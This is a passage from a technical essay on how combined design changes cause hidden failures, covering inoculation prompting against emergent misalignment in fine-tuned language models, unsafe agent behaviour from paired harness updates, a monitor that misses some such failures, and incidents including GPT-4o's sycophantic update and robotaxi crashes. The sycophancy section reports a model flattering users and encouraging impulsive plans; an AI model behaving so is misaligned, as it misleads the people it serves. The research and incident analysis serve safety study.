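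The same question arises for two other remedies they tested. One mixed the bad training examples with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. With insecure code, even training on a mixture that was 90 per cent bad led to misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in ordinary conversation, but 25 per cent of the time when the researchers asked for answers laid out like code. In the original work without good examples, GPT-4o's rate was about 20 per cent normally and 65 per cent with cues from programming. Mixing therefore seems to have helped both with and without such cues, but far more without them, which is the situation developers normally test.

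The other remedy was to train on good conversations afterwards. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o's rate was near zero in ordinary conversation and 0.41 per cent with the code layout. Even at that low rate, a widely used model would answer enough programming questions to show the behaviour regularly.

These experiments used fairly small amounts of supervised training, in which the model copies example answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favours the successful ones. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in its own reinforcement learning, and has begun using inoculation to train its Claude models. Those tests did not restore the training instruction, so they don't show how the models would respond to it.

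Dubiński and colleagues imitated two features of that training. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers to trivia questions instead of another model's, restoring the exact instruction produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, down from 21.6 per cent, and similar or opposite instructions no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the examples also helped. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it reduced the rate under the exact instruction from 18.4 per cent to 3.1 per cent. However, learning from its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in a related test, so a developer would have to check each model separately.

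A different group found the same pattern with an invented word. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model a "quarantine" marker and used it during training on risky advice. Before that training, the model showed the same low rate of misalignment under the normal instruction and under three instructions containing similar cues, such as one that said the assistant was in quarantine mode. Afterwards, every cue raised the rate. Telling the model that it was *not* in quarantine often raised it too, though results varied widely between training runs.

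Developers know the instruction they used, so they can start their search there. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a new instruction brings back more of the behaviour when it puts the model into an internal state closer to the one the original instruction produces. A search-based tester could score instructions by this closeness and concentrate on the nearest ones. This method would be less useful for bad data that developers don't know they have, because they would have no original cue to compare against.

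Further training may also remove the response. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a method that restores the inoculation instruction and trains the model to answer as it would without it. The paper also tests the trained model with reworded and indirect cues, which is necessary because the model might learn to ignore only the instruction's exact wording.

### Updates to an agent's harness

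Developers turn a language model into an agent by giving it a harness, meaning the prompts, memory, skills and tools that let it act. Some agents now update their own harness as they work, for example by saving a lesson from a finished task. The model doesn't change, so each update is easier to isolate than a round of training.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, tested the effects of combining two such updates. In their illustration, one update adds Bob to the group of people who may use the bank accounts an agent knows about, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Either update alone is harmless, but together they let Bob use the account.

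The researchers used existing methods to generate updates to an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, and none was a deliberate attack. For each user request and pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They kept only cases where the agent was safe with neither update, and was safe and still able to do the task with each one alone. They counted a failure if the agent acted unsafely with both updates and its recorded actions showed that the combination caused this.

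They tested groups of three updates the same way, running all eight combinations, as in the delivery vehicle's table. A group counted as a failure only if every smaller combination was safe. In fault-tree terms, each of these failures is a minimal cut set of three updates for that request.

| Set of tests | Pairs that qualified | Pairs that failed | Triples that qualified | Triples that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
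| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | 9 | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

These are the clearest latent interactions among the experiments, because the researchers excluded any failure that an update could cause alone. They may not be rare in use. Once an agent has kept both updates, a single suitable request may be enough to cause a failure, just as F is always 1 once every delivery vehicle has the timer. Approving updates one at a time hides these failures.

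The percentages are much less certain than the existence of the failures. The AgentDojo tests used 60 versions of one banking request about calculating a refund. They combined a single new tool with either one memory update or one of nine prompt updates. All 22 failing pairs therefore contain the same tool, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether one bad prompt update accounts for most of them. On Agent-SafetyBench, two failures in 11 cases are compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 52 per cent, even if the cases are independent.

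Only 157 of the 600 AgentDojo pairs and 11 of the 182 Agent-SafetyBench pairs qualified, so the rates describe updates that had already passed a strict check. Zhang and colleagues say they weren't trying to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems. They used only one language model, Qwen3-32B. A more capable model might detect that it shouldn't use a new tool, or might find more ways to use it.

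Chance could explain some of the failures, because a language model doesn't always respond to the same request in the same way. If a new tool alone leads to an unsafe action in 1 run in 65, and the other update has no effect, about 19 of the 1,243 qualifying pairs would show safe behavior with the tool alone and unsafe behavior with both updates. The researchers found the same number on Agent Security Bench. Their inspection of the agent's actions makes chance a less likely explanation, but they report no repeated runs. Running each combination 20 times would be a better check. Chance is a poor explanation for the AgentDojo results, since the tool alone would have to cause an unsafe action in about 1 run in 7.

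Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If an agent has n stored items in each of three parts of its harness, there are 3n² pairs and n³ triples of items from different parts. With 10 items in each part, that is 1,300 combinations, and a single new item adds 120 more. With 100 in each, there are over a million.

Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that records groups of items that might interact and checks an action only when every item in a group is in use. On AgentDojo, it checked about a third of the agent's actions and let through 2 of the 22 failures. Checking every action let through 1 failure but added about three times as much delay. Because the monitor uses another language model to discard combinations that seem implausible, it could still miss an interaction that looks as unlikely as a ferry setting off a car's anti-theft device.

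Retesting the whole harness after each update let through 6 of the 22. Such a test covers only the items that the agent happens to use during it. A saved memory may go unused until a customer's request brings it together with a tool added several months later.

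## Incidents in deployed learned systems

Researchers in a laboratory can rerun the old model and try every combination of changes, but investigators of a failure in service may have only one version and one recording, which makes it harder to show that the old design would not have failed. The table lists five failures in service between 2018 and 2025.

| System | Requirement | Change or rule | What coincided with it | Result |
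|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Avoid needless hard braking and conflicting brake commands | Wait a second in an emergency; switch off the factory braking | A pedestrian the software kept reclassifying, and an operator looking away | The car killed her |
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | Get out of traffic after a collision | Pull over | A person under the car, a misjudged impact and a map error | The car dragged her |
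| Waymo robotaxis, 2025 | Cross safely when traffic lights are dark | Ask a person to confirm | Dark lights across much of a city | Stopped cars added to congestion |
| Anthropic's Claude, 2025 | Choose words accurately | Rewrite the code and remove a workaround | Certain batch sizes and configurations | Worse answers |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2025 | Make better use of feedback, memory and recent data | Several training changes at once | Nothing rare | Flattering answers |

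The last two were service failures, not accidents. Users got bad answers, and neither company reported an injury.

### Uber, Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system and an operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's report on the crash describes a rule much like the delivery timer.

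Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, and limited increases in braking to 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software began "action suppression", in which it withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not warn the operator when this delay began. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

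After that second, the software braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

The delay helps with false alarms, since many of them clear within a second, but a real emergency usually gets worse in that time. Action suppression began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was going 43 mph and, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, was 22 metres from the woman. A second later it was about 3.5 metres away, and stopping within 3.5 metres would have required more than six times the permitted braking. If an emergency already exceeds the software's limits, it will still exceed them after the delay unless the person moves out of the way.

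Removing only the delay would probably not have saved her. If braking had started at once and built up at the permitted rate, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, not counting the time the brakes take to build pressure. The limits on braking therefore mattered at least as much as the delay.

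The software also recognised the emergency much too late. It first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was over 100 metres away and could have stopped gently. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times, but never as a pedestrian. Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier positions.

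Without a record of her earlier positions, the software usually predicted she would stay where she was. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to build a new record, it predicted she would travel along the next lane. Neither predicted path crossed the car's. Dropping the record may have seemed sensible because positions recorded for a vehicle could mislead the software about a bicycle, but it made a person walking steadily across the road look like a series of objects that weren't crossing it. According to the NTSB, the design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

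Volvo's emergency braking could have acted as a backup, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own automatic braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, and the car was traveling at 43 mph, the top of the system's range for pedestrians. Even so, the simulation is the closest thing in the case to a comparison between the old design and the new one.

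The only remaining protection was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That evening she had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

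None of this was obvious from the service record. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In the previous year and a half, they had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode. In most of these, another vehicle hit the test car, and the test car did not hit a person in any of them.

Switching off the factory braking best fits the definition of a latent interaction because it removed a protection that the original car had. Action suppression was closer to a known trade-off, because Uber's engineers knew that the car would not brake during that second and left braking to the operator. However, the NTSB found that the company had not adequately recognised how easily operators stop paying attention. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision. Uber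 also restored Volvo's factory braking and brought back the second operator.

### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her at nearly 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then drove another 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with her trapped underneath.

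The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading, because it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Moving out of traffic is usually a reasonable way to achieve that, because a car that stays in a busy lane can cause a second collision or block a fire engine. City officials had already complained that Cruise's cars were getting in the way of emergency crews.

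The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, and a redacted version of its analysis appears in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. After some collisions, Cruise's software made an emergency stop and stayed there, and after others it moved to the outermost lane and stopped. In this crash, the software had the woman's position wrong at the moment of impact, so it classified the collision as a side impact and chose the second response. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed put, but the lane's edge was mislabeled on the car's map, and the software did not accept the location as a stopping place.

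If the pull-over rule is the fix, the interaction order is four, because the dragging apparently required the rule, a person under the car, a misjudged impact and a faulty map label.

Multiplying the probabilities of those conditions would greatly underestimate their joint probability, because one circumstance made two of them likely to occur together, as with low sun and the delivery vehicle. Koopman explains that the car's body hid much of the area just in front of it from its lidar, the laser sensor that measures distance. A person close and low enough to end up under the car is therefore also one of the hardest to locate. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, quotes Cruise's description of the defect, which mentions a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground".

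Exponent and Koopman disagree about what this implies. Exponent says it didn't matter that the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian only intermittently, because after a collision it treated everything except vehicles the same way. If so, better recognition would not have prevented the dragging, but a more accurate estimate of her position might have. Koopman notes that the car had tracked her before the first collision and that one of its cameras showed her legs throughout the manoeuvre. He argues that after losing track of someone it had probably just hit, the car should not have moved without approval from Cruise's remote staff.

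The car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and found it already pulling over. The car stopped again because its software treated a slipping wheel as a fault in the car. Otherwise it might have gone up to 100 feet.

An otherwise identical car that stayed still would have hit the woman but not dragged her, so the rule accounts only for the dragging. It is less certain that the rule was a fix in the strict sense. If Cruise's cars had it from the start, it was part of the original design, like the filter on Qantas Flight 72. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. Yet by Cruise's count, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles.

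### Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025

Koopman's remedy, remote approval before a car moves, has a weakness if many cars need approval at once. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, encountered this problem with a similar check for a different situation.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) says that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes first request confirmation that they have made the safest choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

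That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Their requests for confirmation arrived in a burst and formed a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

Suppose the remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute. On an ordinary day they receive one a minute, and cars hardly wait. During a blackout they receive 15 a minute, so the queue grows by five every minute. After 20 minutes, 100 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 10 minutes. With the same staff, a fleet a tenth of the size would send 1.5 requests a minute in the same blackout, and almost no queue would form.

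The checks could therefore become hazardous simply because the fleet grew faster than the staff. Waymo says it is now refining them "to match our current scale". Its account gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from growth and how much from the size of the blackout.

A test with one car and one dark signal would have shown the check working. The failure occurred only when cars in many places made the same harmless request at once, as they did in the blackout. Each stopped car also caused more disruption during the blackout, because traffic was already close to gridlock and emergency crews needed the roads. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. Similarly,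 at AT&T, one switch's recovery caused problems for the next.

Waymo's case fits the pattern of a latent interaction. Its cars' checks at dark traffic signals were a sensible precaution that worked until a rare event. It is harder to say whether the old design, without the checks, would have done better. The cars would have kept moving, but some might have made a dangerous mistake at a dark signal. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

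Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that Waymo was giving its cars more information about regional power failures, which Waymo expects will help them cross dark junctions more decisively. Testers should check this fix for new interactions too, including how the cars respond to an officer directing traffic during a regional outage. During the December blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where drivers have to follow the officer's signals instead of taking turns.

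### Anthropic, August and September 2025

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and separate software, the sampling code, picks one. In December 2024, engineers at Anthropic found that their sampling code for one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable token when the randomness setting was zero, and they added a workaround.

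Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that engineers later traced the loss of the most probable token to mismatched numerical precision. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, converted some steps to 32 bits. In a simplified example, the 16-bit format rounds a probability of 0.2504 to 0.25. If one step sets a cut-off at 0.2504 and another compares the rounded value with it, the most probable token falls below the cut-off and is dropped.

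In August 2025 the engineers deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they believed they had dealt with the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together).

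The same request could work once and fail the next time. The fault also varied with which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may have affected some requests to two other models. The engineers could not reproduce it on one of these, Sonnet 4, but undid the change there too.

This case fits the definition best of the five. The rewrite met its requirement, and the earlier code had avoided the failure only by luck. The failure required the rewrite, the batch size and the configuration together, so the interaction order is three. The delivery vehicle's needless stops could hide a slowly growing error in the same way.

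Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It says it missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, a reason that applies especially to learned systems. A wrong token may leave the final answer good enough to pass, so a test that scores only final answers is a poor way to find faults in the underlying software.

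Comparing the tokens directly would be a more sensitive test. Engineers could give the approximate and exact methods the same probabilities, vary the batch size and configuration, and look for any disagreement. During its investigation, but not before, Anthropic produced a small example that gave wrong results on its usual chips and correct results on ordinary processors. It also found that the exact method was no longer prohibitively slow, which removed the original reason for the approximation, so it switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

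Another of the three faults shows how a change can make an existing failure more common. From 5 August, an error sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread load between servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers. The failure was already occurring before the change, so this was not a latent interaction, but the error and the change together misrouted up to 20 times the share of requests that the error had misrouted alone.

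Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got errors repeatedly while others had no trouble. Meanwhile, a third fault put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. The company received contradictory complaints and did not at first connect their sharp rise with the load change.

### OpenAI, April 2025

OpenAI's case also involved a combination, but did not require unusual circumstances. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, or encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

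OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains model updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate the model's answers. The April update combined changes meant to improve its use of feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they "may have played a part" in making the model sycophantic by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

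An invented example shows how this could happen. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on signals that favour agreeable answers, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. Two changes each move 30 per cent of the total weight from the main signal to the other signals.

| Changes made | Weight on agreeable signals | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
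| Either one | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

Training still favours the frank answer if either change is made alone, but it favours the flattering one if both are made. An engineer who tested the changes separately would see the gap between the two answers narrow but find no failure.

The researchers who ran the harness experiments found pairs of updates that failed in the same way, but they had tested every combination. OpenAI's account includes no such comparison, which for three changes would mean training and testing eight models. Its explanation is plausible, but one change might have caused most of the harm. The company was unsure about the role of memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no clear evidence of a general effect.

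The main difference between this case and a latent interaction is how soon the failure appeared. Ordinary conversation triggered it once the update was out, and two days of monitoring convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Testing rare conditions together would not have helped, because testers had already seen the behaviour, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, but its checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. The model did well on the other tests, and users in a small trial liked it. The trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

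### What the companies chose to disclose

Only the Uber report came from an independent investigator, the NTSB, though it still depended on recordings that Uber supplied. The other companies described their own failures or paid for the investigation, and chose what to publish.

Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise initially told some regulators only that its car had stopped after hitting the woman. Anyone compiling accidents from those statements would have recorded an ordinary collision and seen no problem with the pull-over rule.

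Cruise then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what it had told officials. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's meetings with several agencies on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to rely on a full video to show officials what had happened, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody pointed out the dragging. The firm found no evidence that Cruise had intended to mislead officials.

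Quinn Emanuel listed among the limits of its review that it had not interviewed the regulators or assessed whether Cruise's cars or safety processes were adequate. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, adds that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM. Its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

A report with such limits can still be useful if it contains enough detail. Koopman built his timeline from the same documents and reached harsher conclusions about the car's design than those in the reports. Nobody could build such a timeline from Waymo's account, because it gives the number of dark signals but not how long any car waited.

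Anthropic said that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little about the changes. In both cases, users noticed the problem before the company explained it. Companies face much less pressure to publish an explanation when a fault affects only a few people or makes answers only slightly worse, so the latent interactions that are hardest to notice are probably the least likely to appear in a post-mortem.

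These accounts also rarely include the number of changes that went well. OpenAI is a partial exception because it mentions five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. If the April update was one of the five, the observed failure rate was one in five, but with so few updates the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 per cent.

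## How safety cases have handled design changes

Unlike a post-mortem, a safety case is written before a failure happens. If it is written well, anyone who later changes the design can see which parts of its reasoning no longer hold.

### What a safety case contains

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 2001) divides a safety case into four elements. The requirements state what must be true for the system to count as safe. The evidence consists of tests, analyses and studies. The argument explains why the evidence satisfies the requirements, usually through a series of smaller claims. The context records the conditions under which all this holds, including any assumptions.

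A fragment of the delivery vehicle's safety case before the timer might contain these claims.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The vehicle is acceptably safe for people on foot | The three claims below |
| It brakes for people it can see | Track tests with a dummy |
| It always brakes when it cannot see | Track tests with the camera unplugged |
| It stops within 2.5 metres of braking | Brake measurements |

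The safety case covers driving on quiet streets at 5 metres per second. One assumption is that the software always notices when it has lost the picture. The argument is that the vehicle brakes in time whether or not it has a picture, except when someone steps out less than 2.5 metres ahead. The makers would have to argue separately that such cases are rare enough.

Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which puts claims in rectangles and evidence in circles and joins them with arrows. A GSN diagram of this fragment would still omit the reason for braking without a picture, because that reason was never recorded. A later engineer could then wrongly assume the rule was meant to protect the vehicle.

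The British Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report. The report summarises the argument and evidence at one point in time, whereas the operator should keep the case up to date throughout the system's life.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling from a tanker. Two warnings came within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling. About six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) explains that the crew couldn't reach the fire, and that the part of the fuselage where it burned had no automatic fire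 suppression.

The fire aboard RAF Nimrod XV230 needed fuel and a hot surface in the same compartment, a bay beside the No. 7 fuel tank. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, attributes the fire to design flaws from three periods.

| About | Design decision | Purpose | Part in the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Cross-feed duct, part of the original design | Restart an engine in flight with hot air from another | Put a hot pipe in the bay |
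| 1979 | Cooling pack supplied through the duct | Extra cooling | Kept the pipe hot for longer |
| 1989 | Permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment | Longer flights | Let fuel overflow into the bay |

According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of the bay. A contributor to *Nimrod Airworthiness*, a thread on a pilots' forum, explains that the duct had to be full of hot air whenever the cooling pack ran.

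The Nimrod's first refuelling equipment was installed as an emergency measure for the Falklands War. The RAF Museum's *Air-to-air refuelling in the Falklands War* says the Ministry of Defence ordered it on 13 April 1982 and the first test flight was 17 days later. The equipment allowed one Nimrod to stay on patrol for 19 hours.

Fuel in the bay and an exposed hot pipe together formed a minimal cut set. How far refuelling was to blame depends on where the fuel came from, which is uncertain because most of the wreckage disappeared. According to *NIM, vicinity Kandahar Afghanistan, 2006*, the RAF's board of inquiry thought the fuel probably came from either an overflow from the No. 1 tank during refuelling or a leak from a pipe or coupling. Haddon-Cave considered an overflow most likely. If he was right, the original aircraft would have avoided this fire, and the case fits the definition of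 a latent interaction. A leaking coupling would make that less clear, since Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s.

After the crash, the RAF addressed both conditions in the cut set. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF limited the fuel in the No. 1 tank, which makes an overflow less likely, and stopped crews from using the hot-air pipe to the cooling pack.

Military aircraft didn't need a safety case until September 2002, so there was none to update when engineers made these changes. BAE Systems (the manufacturer) and the ministry's Nimrod project team compiled one between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave concluded that if they had done this carefully, they would have identified the fire risks from both the duct and the refuelling equipment, and prevented the accident.

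The danger from the duct was on the list as Hazard H73. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. According to the review, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left that way. The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004, during the work, the duct to the cooling pack ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

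The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, but the aircraft had changed during that time. XV230 entered service in October 1969 and could not refuel in the air for its first twelve and a half years, so those years provided no evidence about the risk of an overflow during refuelling.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says that nobody from the Nimrods' home base had helped write the safety case, and very few there knew it existed. He had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to make clear that they are for managing risk, not assuming safety. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but the military manual still uses the old name.

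### Tracing a change through the argument

Kelly and McDermid's method is for existing safety cases. A change can challenge a safety case's requirements, evidence or context. Regulators add requirements after an accident, and service records may contradict a predicted failure rate. Context can change even if the design doesn't. For example, a train's warning buzzer protects passengers only if drivers respond to it, but after enough needless warnings, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking.

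The method has five steps. First, someone recognises the challenge. Engineers then mark the element it affects, trace the damage through the argument, choose a remedy, and repair the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards.

If evidence comes into doubt, so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top-level claim. If the context changes, the doubt also spreads downwards to everything that relied on that context. These rules identify the parts of the safety case that a change could undermine, and an engineer decides which of them it actually does. Kelly and McDermid advise recording the reason whenever somebody decides that a change has no effect.

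In Kelly and McDermid's example, a nuclear reactor's protection system has to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest test took 2.4 seconds. Someone then finds a flaw in the analysis tool. This casts doubt on the tool's results, and therefore on the 2.7-second claim and on whether the system meets the 5-second requirement, but the test results still support the requirement with time to spare. Kelly and McDermid recommend building in such safety margins and using different kinds of evidence. They would probably rerun the analysis with a corrected tool, and if the new answer were 2.9 seconds, only the 2.7-second claim would need rewording.

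For rare joint conditions, however, test results are a poor substitute for the analysis. Testers time only the paths through the program that they happen to run, while the analysis is meant to find the slowest path, even if it requires three unusual conditions. If the analysis is in doubt, there may be no evidence of how long that path takes, even though the timing margin looks comfortable.

The delivery vehicle's timer contradicts the claim that the vehicle always brakes when it cannot see, so the top claim loses its support. Kelly and McDermid ask whether engineers can weaken the requirements, restrict the context or find more evidence. The engineers might weaken the claim to say that the vehicle always brakes *within one second* of losing the picture. New tests would confirm this, but the delay would increase the vehicle's stopping distance from 2.5 metres to 7.5.

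Restricting the context to lower speeds could work. At v metres per second, the vehicle travels v metres during the delay and, with the same brakes, another v²/10 metres while stopping. For the total to be 2.5 metres, the speed must be about 2 metres per second. A vehicle that slow might get in other people's way. Kelly and McDermid treat every remedy as a new change that may damage another part of the argument, so the engineers would have to repeat the steps.

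### Checking evidence by version number

Engineers may not realise that a change has made old evidence irrelevant. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes using a computer to check for this. Each piece of evidence would have a version number and an input manifest, which lists everything the evidence came from and the version of each. The evidence is out of date if any input now has a later version than the one listed in the manifest.

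Suppose the timer changes the delivery vehicle's braking software from version 1.0 to 1.1.

| Evidence | Input manifest | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with a dummy | Camera 1.0, recognition software 1.0, braking software 1.0 | Out of date |
| Tests with the camera unplugged | Camera 1.0, braking software 1.0 | Out of date |
| Brake measurements | Brakes 1.0, tyres 1.0 | Current |

The computer could also find arguments that cite two versions of the same evidence. With fuller records, it could trace indirect inputs, such as a component's life test result that was used in a failure modes analysis, which was then used in a fault tree.

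Jaradat and colleagues' example is a system that warns lorry drivers when fuel is low. The warning matters because a lorry that loses its engine also loses power to its steering and brakes. The designers had used a model checker to show that the software's five tasks could not block each other. If an engineer merged two of those tasks, the architecture would get a new version number, and automated checks would mark the old analysis as suspect. They could also mark a claim that refers to a task removed by the merge. Jaradat and colleagues had not yet built or tested these checks.

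For the delivery vehicle, the check identifies the right test, but the engineers could still miss the problem. Suppose the instructions for the unplugged-camera test require only that the vehicle stop. The new vehicle stops after 7.5 metres, so the tester records a pass against version 1.1 and the warning disappears. If the instructions had given the required stopping distance, or the reason for it, the vehicle would have failed.

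Kelly and McDermid's tracing can also miss assumptions that were never written down. If the original argument had included only the claim about people the vehicle can see, the timer would not have contradicted it. They acknowledge that many safety cases treat context as common knowledge and leave assumptions unstated, so working out the effect of a change takes "detective work". A version check doesn't help either, because an unwritten assumption has no version number. Tracing dependencies in the design itself has a similar gap, as the pedestrian example showed.

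*Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of the methods, reports that companies still update safety cases by hand, which is expensive and prone to mistakes. It also finds that existing methods mark more elements than a change really affects. This is cautious, but an engineer who has dismissed many false warnings may also dismiss a real one. A warning about a latent interaction is easy to dismiss because the link looks so unlikely.

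Operators can also write a safety case for the change alone, and the CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, publishes guidance on judging such cases in *Assessment of Change Safety Cases*. Limiting the case to the change saves work if most of the system stays the same. But a safety case covering only the Nimrod's refuelling equipment could have been right about that equipment and left out a duct that other engineers had designed twenty years earlier.

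### Confirmation bias

People may write down every assumption and still not look for facts that contradict them. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson criticises safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, because they ask engineers to argue that a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. He called many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies and warned that a GSN diagram has the desired answer at the top before anyone has done the work.

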